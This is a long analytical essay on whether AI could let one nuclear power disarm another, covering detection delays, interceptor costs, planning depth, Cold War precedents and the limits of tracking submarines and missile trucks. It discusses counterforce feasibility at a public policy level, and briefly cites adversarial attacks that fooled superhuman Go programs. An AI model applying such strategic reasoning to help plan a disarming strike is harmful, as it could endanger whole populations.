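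Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published the idea. AI could make this sort of secrecy more common. Winter-Levy observed that if a country suddenly got much better at analyzing intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not know. A plan to fill the ocean with sensors would be much easier to see. Concealment can leave a defender vulnerable for a time even when progress is slow. In the slow case, a defender that noticed nothing until the threat was usable would be exposed for ten years.

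A government may also see a threat long before acting on it. One expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Detection time should therefore run until officials are convinced enough to spend money, which may be years after the first intelligence report.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a similar mismatch in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In their model, commercial AI drives smooth improvement in the technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret, while the technologies for detecting such programs improve in bursts. Past improvements in detection fit this pattern. The discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 led to stronger inspection powers, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led to better analysis of trade data. Allison and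 Herzog offer the model to organize thinking, not as a forecast. A nuclear power that waited for a crisis before upgrading its forces would be worse off than the inspectors were, because it might not discover its weakness until it was attacked.

In an example from Pruet and colleagues, undersea sensing makes ten years of progress per year from 2030. Around 2035, it would surpass the level assumed for the end of the last Columbia-class submarine's service life, about five years before that submarine was first deployed. The navy would still be building submarines to a design whose assumptions about detection no longer held.

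Nobody knows whether a tenfold acceleration is realistic. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, the same ratio. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making flawed theories predict well enough for researchers to keep using them. Few measurements of AI's effect on science exist so far, and Pruet and colleagues see no sound way to project them forward.

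The best reason to expect short windows is that a defender may be able to respond without building a new fleet. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out that a country can hide its missile trucks better by putting netting over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI. If an adequate response took six months instead of ten years, the fast case would have no window, but the concealed case would still have one of two and a half years. When defenders can respond quickly, most of the danger comes from detecting the threat late, so better intelligence helps them more than faster construction.

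The time available to a defender can also shrink while nothing visible changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own program before the other catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power. In the model's illustrative scenario, catching up takes 12 months if the secret program starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow by the end of the first year.

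Shorter warning also makes deterrence more expensive, because inspectors have to look more often. In the same example, chips accumulate smoothly, but in the nineteenth month the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pause, so the agreement no longer makes sense.

### The price of one more missile

The outcome of an arms race can depend on what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a country can build another missile for $1 million, and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender can't keep up by matching the attacker's spending. If each side spends $1 billion, the attacker gets 1,000 missiles and the defender gets 100 interceptors, and the gap widens with every further billion.

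Now suppose that AI lets the country building interceptors make each one for $100,000, while its rival still pays $1 million for a missile. The same budgets buy 1,000 missiles and 10,000 interceptors. If the rival answered each new batch of interceptors by building more missiles, it would fall further behind with each round of spending.

The price of an interceptor can fall to the break-even point gradually. If it started at $10 million and halved every year, it would pass the break-even point of $1 million after about three years and four months. Building more missiles would then change from a good response to more interceptors into a waste of money, and the rival would have to find another response. This reversal depends on a gap in AI ability, because if missiles got cheaper at the same rate, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile.

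Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics, because making aerospace equipment is largely office work. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

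These figures support a smaller saving than the example needs. If AI made all the research, administration and sales work free, 31 to 51 percent of the two companies' costs would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings from cheaper components and from the engineering work involved in production. But a tenfold cut would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to the break-even point, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

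Assuming one interceptor per missile is also very optimistic, at least for weapons in space. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national missile defense system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the largest item is a constellation of 7,800 satellites, at $22 million each, that could engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost simultaneously. That works out at 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, per missile. Even if each missile cost $100 million, the satellites would have to become about 170 times cheaper for the defender to break even.

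The Space Force general in charge of Golden Dome told lawmakers that such estimates "just take the cost of a legacy system" and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about the price of each satellite, but it is less persuasive about how many satellites are needed, because satellites in low orbit are always moving and most are out of range when a missile takes off. Faster interceptors could reduce the number needed, but cheaper engineering alone would not.

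In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker's interceptors only need to stop the missiles that survive its first strike, which is easier than stopping a whole arsenal. The ability to stop ten missiles might then be useful, but it would not be enough against one surviving American submarine, which can carry twenty and could fire them in quick succession.

Decoys favor the missile builder. If each missile released ten decoys that the defense could not tell from the real warhead, the defense would need eleven interceptors. Even at $100,000 apiece, those would cost $1.1 million, so the two sides' costs would be roughly equal again. Missile defense may well have a cost threshold, but on current evidence AI would have to do much more than make engineers more productive to reach it.

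### Seeing further ahead than an opponent

Pruet and colleagues describe another way that a steady gain could have an abrupt effect. A planner with limited time, computing power and information can work out the consequences of its actions only so many decisions ahead. They call this depth its planning horizon. In a trap, a move looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead to see the harm.

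A small difference in foresight can decide whether a trap works. Suppose that during a crisis one country withdraws its patrol aircraft from a strait, and its opponent uses the opening to send submarines through to the open sea. Several decisions later, the first country has placed sensors and ships along the only route home. If the danger becomes visible on the sixth decision, an opponent who can see only five decisions ahead sends its submarines out, while one who can see six keeps them in port.

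Pruet and colleagues expect a country's options to increase in jumps as it becomes able to plan further ahead than common traps take to play out. The best traps bring a large gain if they work and only a small loss if the opponent doesn't take the bait. AI would make traps easier to devise, so they could multiply even if nobody intended to escalate a conflict.

Traps of this kind are common in chess, even in games between experts. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, examined 50 games between grandmasters. In 52 percent of the games, there was at least one position where a program searching eight steps ahead gave the best move a significantly different value than one searching two steps ahead. In one position, the shallow search recommended moving Black's king into the corner. White could then advance a pawn, trap a rook and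 eventually force Black to give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. The deeper search chose a quiet pawn move that prevented this.

But looking further ahead takes much more computation. In an experiment with programs that had no built-in knowledge of chess, Ramanujan and colleagues found that searching two steps ahead meant examining about 1,000 positions, four steps 10,000, and six steps 200,000. The six-step program examined 200 times as many positions as the two-step program and scored 66 percent against it. If strategy works similarly, even a large lead in computing power would allow a search only a few steps deeper.

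AI might extend its planning horizon more easily by making fewer mistakes, because errors compound over many steps. Scores on fifty-step puzzles can jump for the same reason. If a planner predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time, its whole forecast is more likely right than wrong for only six steps. At 99 percent, that rises to 68 steps. This effect is the best support for the argument about planning depth.

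Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions in some settings. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that earlier research found this effect strongest in games with many options at each step, where similar positions can have very different values and the player can judge a position only crudely. The problem is rare in real games such as chess, but a nuclear crisis arguably fits this description better than chess does.

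A stronger player can also fall into traps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes games in which an adversary lured superhuman Go programs into losing a large ring of stones. Searching more made the programs harder to fool but still left them vulnerable, and the average gap between their fatal mistake and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4.

Chess and Go players see the whole board and know the rules, but no government does in a crisis. Direct evidence about AI in such conditions is scarce. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models through simulated nuclear crises because earlier studies had theorized about AI's strategic reasoning without data on its decisions. Better planning would probably matter most in bargaining, or in maneuvering an opponent's forces into places where they were easier to attack. It would matter less once fighting began, since a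 submarine crew with orders to retaliate does not need to outplan the opponent to carry them out.

### Does uncertainty blur the threshold?

A government that ordered a splendid first strike would be risking its existence on a probability of success it could not check, because nobody can rehearse destroying every submarine, truck and silo at once. Winter-Levy noted that an attacker could not test its malware on the opponent's command network, because the test might look like the beginning of the attack. It would have to practice on a model built from its limited knowledge of a secret system. Lalwani asked how a president would react to hearing that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She expected the president to have doubts, partly because the other side could use AI to improve its deception.

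Doubts like these limit how confident an attacker can be. Suppose a tracking system finds each of ten submarines 99 percent of the time if it works as intended, but there is a one in five chance that the opponent has fooled the whole system. The chance of finding all ten falls from 90 to 72 percent, and better sensors can never raise it above 80 percent. By the formula for a first strike, the prize would have to be worth at least a quarter of the damage from retaliation for an attack to be worthwhile, however good the sensors became.

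A navy can remove some of this doubt by practicing in peacetime. Lieber and Press say that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. But to be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one submarine in a hundred, a navy needs about 300 successes without a failure. If ten submarines each make three patrols a year and each patrol counts as one test, that takes ten years. AI could improve the sensors in months, but it could not make the opponent's submarines patrol more often. The navy would also learn nothing from these tests about countermeasures that the opponent was saving for a war.

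Uncertainty offers less protection in a crisis. The formula assumes that a country is safe if it waits, but a leader may expect an attack. If that leader considers only the damage, and expects the same damage from the opponent's first strike as from its retaliation, striking first looks better whenever the chance of success is greater than the chance of being left alone. A leader who put the risk of attack at 10 percent would need to be 90 percent sure of success, or about 99 percent sure of finding each submarine. If the risk of attack were 50 percent, the leader would need only a 50 percent chance of success, or about 93 percent per submarine. Sensors that are too weak to make a first strike attractive in peacetime could therefore make one attractive in a crisis.

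Uncertainty alarms a defender sooner, even though it may delay an attacker's decision to act. A government that cannot measure its rival's sensors might think the sensors could find each of its submarines anywhere from 80 to 99 percent of the time. Its estimated chance of losing the whole fleet would then range from 11 to 90 percent, and a cautious government plans for the higher figure.

American politics in the late 1970s and early 1980s followed this pattern. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that some experts argued the uncertainties of any nuclear attack would prevent the Soviet Union from exploiting its supposed ability to destroy American missiles. The "window of vulnerability" still became a prominent political issue, and it opened the way for the MX and Trident II missiles and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program.

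## Have nuclear powers been surprised by a threshold before?

The alarm over American missile silos was one of several occasions in the Cold War when a government decided that the nuclear balance was not what it had thought. In the episodes below, one side had, or seemed to have, an advantage that the other could not quickly cancel. None ended in a nuclear attack, but that is reassuring only if the reasons no attack occurred still hold.

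### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some prominent people wanted it to go to war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build their own. Starting a war because a rival will probably be much stronger later is called preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, then out of office, among its advocates. The mathematician John von Neumann and General Curtis LeMay made similar arguments at times. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread in postwar American air planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it.

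The Office of Net Assessment report considers several explanations for why Truman's government never did it: the arsenal was small, Western armies had demobilized, officials thought they had more time, and many people believed that bombing alone could not force a surrender. It finds each explanation incomplete. Truman could have ordered more bombs, for example, and Japan had just surrendered after losing two cities. The report gives the most weight to Americans' moral aversion to starting wars.

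The military explanation is stronger than that report suggests. As Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a committee set up by the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that the Soviet Union could keep fighting even after atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities. The war plan the chiefs approved that December assumed the Allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe and would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa. For anyone who believed this, preventive war meant another world war that began with an atomic bombardment. Moral aversion and military doubt were both reasons not to attack, so the monopoly does not show what a president would have done with a lead he thought was decisive.

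Truman did try to use the bomb politically. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he sent B-29 bombers to Europe, though they were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. Stalin became more stubborn under American pressure because he feared that any concession would invite more of it.

Eisenhower faced the question of preventive war again in the early 1950s, when some senior officers still thought it was realistic. He rejected it at a press conference in 1954 for "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else".

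### The Soviet bomb arrives early

In mid-1948, the American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* put the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support the work. Washington had also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, but there were deposits in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia.

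The analysts had one good clue, which may have misled them. They had learned that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the project's lack of progress. That was probably true, since the test came twenty months after the Soviet government's own target date. But the project could fall behind the Soviet schedule and still finish earlier than the Americans expected.

A history published by the CIA notes that a report repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that analysts used the date again after the test, three days before Truman announced that the bomb had exploded.

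The mistake did less harm than it might have because the Soviet Union could not quickly build an arsenal after its first test. It did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1, or for a third until December 28. The United States had 369 weapons in 1950. In January of that year Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, and in April an official study known as NSC 68 warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. Rearmament began in earnest after North Korea invaded the South in June, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The United States therefore had several years to respond before the Soviet arsenal became a serious danger. It would not have had that time if the Soviet breakthrough had been a way to disable the American command network, because such an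 attack would have required no plutonium or factory.

### Vulnerable bombers and the missile gap

In 1951 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization it funded, where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the work, came to think the more important question was how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack on those bases. By 1954 his team had concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. They recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refueling.

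This threshold had gone unnoticed even though it required no new invention and followed from where the Air Force planned to put its aircraft and from a Soviet bomb that everyone knew about. A full response took most of a decade. The Air Force changed its basing plans, and by 1960 it kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The Soviet Union did not exploit the weakness in the meantime. It had far fewer long-range bombers than the United States, and Holloway writes that neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

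The next shock was much more public. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. The missile could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, down from about 14 hours. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that an observer could plausibly have predicted the leap. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and once they had the range they would break the speed record by a huge margin.

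American officials had underestimated the Soviet bomb, but many now overestimated Soviet missiles. They feared a "missile gap", just as Air Force intelligence had predicted a "bomber gap" in 1955. Spy-plane photographs gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the missile gap, and by the summer of 1961 satellite pictures had shown that it favored the United States. In 1962 the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72. Sputnik had helped widen that lead. The Naval Submarine League notes that the launch led Washington to speed up its land-based missile programs and the submarine-launched Polaris.

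Nikita Khrushchev tried hard to exploit his apparent lead. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, and in June 1961 he made a similar demand, again giving them six months. Eisenhower and Kennedy refused, and he backed down both times.

The actual imbalance was more dangerous than the imaginary one. It was the background to the American first-strike plan of 1961 and to Khrushchev's decision in 1962 to send missiles to Cuba. Holloway thinks Khrushchev's main goal was probably to strengthen the Soviet Union's strategic position. The side that was behind made the move that set off the Cuban missile crisis, so a temporary advantage can be dangerous both because leaders may exploit it and because their rivals may take desperate risks to get rid of it.

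*History, Strategy, and Technology* (Long, 2026) describes the Soviet strategic force in 1962 as small and "woefully inadequate in terms of survivability." The Soviet Union had solved this problem by the end of the decade, when its force had become much harder to destroy and had roughly as many weapons as the American one.

### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building missile defenses around Moscow. The United States responded partly by developing missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and began deploying them in 1970. Its planners expected these missiles to preserve deterrence by overwhelming the defenses.

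The two governments then agreed to limit missile defenses. Robert McNamara had pressed the Soviet premier for limits in 1967, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. This removed much of the original reason for multiple warheads. But the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers and not warheads, partly because the United States saw little reason to give up its lead. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, calls the policy of these years "Many swords, few shields".

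The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years, until the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles in the mid-1970s. A single Soviet missile could then threaten several American silos, which led to fears of a "window of vulnerability". Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. American officials had known about the technology but misjudged what it would do to their own forces once the Soviet Union had it too.

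### Tracking Soviet submarines

The longest-lasting advantage was in tracking submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet missile submarines, as Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones. Many also had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, while American submarines could sail straight into two oceans.

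In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green concluded that American intelligence for attacking nuclear forces had been far better than most knowledgeable experts believed. They traced the history of intelligence programs against submarines and mobile missiles, including networks of underwater microphones, ships towing sonar arrays, and interception of Soviet signals. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected critics to object to how often the argument relied on words such as "likely" and "could have". That objection is fair, because following a submarine in peacetime is strong evidence that a navy could have sunk that submarine, but not that the navy could have sunk the whole fleet at once.

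The Soviet Union took a long time to respond. From the late 1960s, a spy in the US Navy could tell it about American operations. It later gave its submarines longer-range missiles, so they could stay in protected waters near home, and built quieter boats. Even so, Long writes that American undersea dominance began to erode, modestly, only at the very end of the Cold War.

In those two decades the United States never used its advantage to attack. The most likely reason is that sinking every Soviet submarine would still have left the Soviet missiles on land. It did plan to use the advantage in a war, and by the mid-1980s American officials were saying publicly that their submarines would hunt Soviet missile submarines from the start. If outside experts underestimated this program for decades, other nuclear forces may also have come closer to a threshold than anyone outside a few governments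 knows.

### How often does technology jump?

These episodes all come from one rivalry. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers a wider sample of 38 technological trends, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, projected each trend's past rate of progress forward and measured how many years early each new advance arrived. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

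Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one jump of a hundred years or more. In 12, the researchers judged such a jump clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. That is about a third of the 38, but they had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

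AI Impacts traced all the clear technological jumps it found of a century or more to ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts estimates at roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1960, nuclear weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

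Even this leap was much smaller when measured by the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The data are thin, and the TNT figure excludes the other costs of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign that the atomic bomb made destruction suddenly cheaper. By the end of its 1946 tests, the United States had built only nine bombs and exploded five of them.

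The same pattern appears across the survey. Single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for other measures. A nuclear planner cares most about how much of an opponent's force would survive an attack. That depends on the number of weapons, their accuracy and reliability, and knowledge of where the targets are, so a jump in one of these does not necessarily cause a jump in how much of the force would survive.

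Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If this is right, a government that had just seen one surprising advance would have less time than usual before the next.

### Strong deterrence or slow technology?

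On one reading, deterrence has already survived the kind of shock that people fear from AI. It survived the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile, multiple warheads and submarine tracking, and no leader used a temporary lead to start a nuclear war. Holloway provides the best support for this view, writing that in the 1950s each side had a strong incentive to strike first and feared that the other would. But by the middle of the decade the leaders of the nuclear powers all understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and each knew that the others understood it, which restrained them when the military balance did not.

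*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mainly credits the slow pace of progress, along with deterrence theory and "dumb luck". Each component of a modern missile force had a modest effect and arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. The essay contrasts this with a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been "dearly tempted" to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack before Washington did.

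Eisenhower's behavior counts against this example. In the mid-1950s the United States had far more bombers than the Soviet Union, and bases much closer to its targets, but he still ruled out preventive war. The essay's defenders could answer that bombers take hours to arrive and some would not get through, so he never had the option the example describes. That answer is fairly persuasive, but if it is right, nobody has observed how a leader behaves with such an option.

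The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a capability that arrives suddenly, and the United States did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. This is only weak evidence for the optimistic reading, because the United States took years to build a large arsenal after the bomb's sudden invention. The American stockpile did not pass 27,000 weapons until 1962, when the Soviet Union had about 3,300.

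Six peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that the side ahead will not attack. Even if it had a 39 percent chance of attacking each time, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no attack in six independent cases. The real cases were not independent, since they involved the same two countries and often the same leaders. In most of them, the side ahead also had no realistic prospect of disarming its opponent. If only two cases offered that prospect, which is probably generous, even a 78 percent chance of attack in each would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no attack.

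Both readings predict peace when technology arrives slowly, so more cases of that kind would not help much in choosing between them. They differ over what would follow if a state gained a sudden, usable advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns more generally that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons they can apply directly.

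The record is more informative about adaptation, which usually took five to twenty years and did not always come from foresight. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that the American mix of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the military services, and that the strategic arguments for it came later. This is encouraging in one way, since a country can become harder to disarm without predicting the threat. But the services needed years and very large budgets to build those forces, and a fast takeoff might allow only months.

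It is also unclear what makes a country adapt quickly. The Soviet Union fixed its weakness in missiles within about eight years but remained behind in undersea warfare for more than twenty. Long writes that scholars still know relatively little about why the competition unfolded as it did.

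## Could AI take away a country's ability to strike back?

During the Cold War, governments usually had years to repair a weakness in their nuclear forces. AI could take that time away only if it helped an attacker find hidden weapons, destroy protected ones, block the order to retaliate or shoot down whatever the victim still launched. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do enough of each to make a disarming attack practical.

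In Pimpale's scenario, the United States or China has a clear lead in AI that can do most programming and routine office work, and uses it to develop satellites, sensors and interceptors faster and more cheaply. The AI does not need to be superintelligent. For the attack to succeed, it must leave the victim too little time to launch its silo missiles on warning, it must find or disable most of the submarines and missile trucks, and the attacker's missile defenses must stop the few missiles that remain. Pimpale thinks a country could become capable of such an attack two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

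Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that deterrence will probably hold. They agree that AI could help with all these tasks, but say the attacker would have to succeed at nearly all of them at once, without a rehearsal, against an opponent who reacts. If an attack had five independent parts that each worked 90 percent of the time, all five would work only 59 percent of the time. Pimpale answers that the other parts could be imperfect if missile defenses were good, so his case depends heavily on those defenses.

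Some countries are also closer than others to losing their ability to strike back. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) noted that some Western scholars thought the United States might already be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that some Chinese strategists feared the same. China has built many more launchers since then, but a small arsenal can be near that threshold even without AI.

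### Submarines

The argument that AI could find submarines depends on combining weak clues. Winter-Levy described a system that would merge sonar with magnetic detectors, radar satellites that search for wakes, underwater drones and intercepted signals. Each source is noisy, but a program that analyzed them together might detect a submarine that human analysts would miss. Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be enough. He expects most of the progress to come from software, which programmers can improve without building new hardware.

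In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Part of his argument concerns false alarms. A sensor network in a noisy ocean must constantly check whether signals come from a submarine. If it makes a million checks an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 10,000, it will raise 100 false alarms an hour in an ocean that may hold ten real submarines. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the network less sensitive, but it will then miss faint signals from real submarines.

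Combining sensors greatly reduces false alarms. If two independent sensors had to agree, and each gave a false alarm once in 10,000 readings, they would give one together only about once every four days. But both would have to be within range of the submarine. If each detected it half the time, both would detect it only a quarter of the time.

An attacker also has to link separate detections into a track that shows where each submarine is going. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can lose its targets when false alarms are dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. AI could write better software, but it could not recover information the sensors never collected.

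Movement adds more uncertainty. If a searcher needs time T to sweep an area once, its chance of having found a randomly moving submarine by time t is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

That gives 63 percent after one full sweep, 95 percent after three and 99 percent after 4.6. Better sensors shorten T, but the curve never reaches 100 percent. An attacker would also have to keep tracking the submarines it found first while it looked for the rest.

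Sound is still the most useful signal, but it travels unpredictably. The Miyako Strait, one of China's routes to the open Pacific, is 250 kilometers wide. Stefanick quotes a Chinese study which estimated that an American seabed array there could detect a slow submarine from between 5 and 63 kilometers away, depending on conditions and method. Covering the strait could therefore take from two to 25 arrays. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

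Other ways of detecting submarines also have drawbacks. A submarine's magnetic field is detectable at about one kilometer, and it weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at ten kilometers takes a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors can detect it at six kilometers. Even at that range, continuously watching 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take nearly 90,000 drones, and American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers. Radar satellites can detect wakes in some conditions, but Stefanick found no public evidence that they can reliably find submarines moving slowly at great depth.

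Laser satellites can detect submarines down to about 200 meters, according to Pimpale, but not through cloud or ice. He points out that an attacker can wait for good weather, though the wait might be long. If five patrol areas were each clear on three days in ten, independently of one another, all five would be clear on about one day in 400.

Pimpale is also somewhat hopeful about detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through almost anything, including detectors, which is why one existing detector uses 50,000 tons of water. Researchers have recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms. But neutrinos spread out as they travel, so a detector that worked 20 meters from a reactor would receive 25 million times fewer of them at 100 kilometers. Pimpale suggests that quantum effects might compensate for this loss, but says it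 is unknown whether this is physically possible.

An attacker could instead follow each submarine from port, as the US Navy often did during the Cold War. In 1985 the Navy had 96 attack submarines for this work in the Atlantic and Pacific, but by late 2022 it had 50. Drones would be cheaper, and AI could make them better at navigating alone. They would still have to match a submarine's speed for weeks, stay quiet and report their position without giving themselves away. Stefanick does not expect them to manage this reliably in the next decade or two, mainly because they lack endurance. Pimpale suggests powering them with small nuclear sources, which could take a year or more to develop.

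Much of this technology also helps the defender. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where those countries can lay sensors on the seabed and use loud active sonar without worrying about being heard. If these defenses detect intruders at rate a, and an intruder detects missile submarines at rate b, the chance that the defenders detect first is a/(a + b). If the defenders' rate were three times the intruder's, they would detect first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected pursuer past friendly sensors.

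Stefanick's case is weaker in a rapid AI takeoff, for two reasons. He assumes that rivals' undersea technology improves roughly in parallel, whereas Pimpale imagines one side gaining years on the other. He also writes mostly about tracking submarines through a long crisis or war, while a surprise attacker needs to locate them only once. These points weaken his 20-year forecast much more than his arguments about noise, range and endurance, which would apply however much AI a navy had.

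### Missile trucks

Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks at their bases and send them out when tension rises. Pimpale therefore counts the trucks as fixed targets in a surprise peacetime attack. Both countries could quickly change this by keeping some trucks on patrol all the time.

Trucks on the road are easier to find than submarines, and AI is well suited to finding them. Winter-Levy said the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could learn to recognize the trucks from existing images, including those from parades in Beijing. This would shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard.

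The size of that area depends on how recently a satellite passed over. Half an hour after the last pass, a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is about 80 square kilometers. Pimpale puts the current gap between radar satellite passes at roughly half an hour, and says the United States and China are both working toward continuous coverage. The first satellites of the American system are due to launch in 2028. Neither country needs advanced AI to build such a system, although AI would help interpret the images. The attacker's missile also takes time to arrive, and if it can't be redirected in flight, a truck with ten minutes' notice could still be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometers.

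Lalwani recommended a paper by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of the Carnegie Endowment, on netting, decoys and other ways to hide trucks. Decoys make each detection less certain and use up the attacker's weapons. If a country had 100 real trucks and 900 convincing copies, an attacker would have to destroy ten vehicles for each real one.

Pimpale thinks that a defender could take such measures within months. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and cloth on top blocks cameras. An attacker might respond with satellite lasers that detect exhaust gases leaking from the tunnel. The defender could then seal the tunnel and filter the air, or use electric trucks. The result would resemble the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The trucks might survive, but they would no longer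 be a cheap way to protect missiles.

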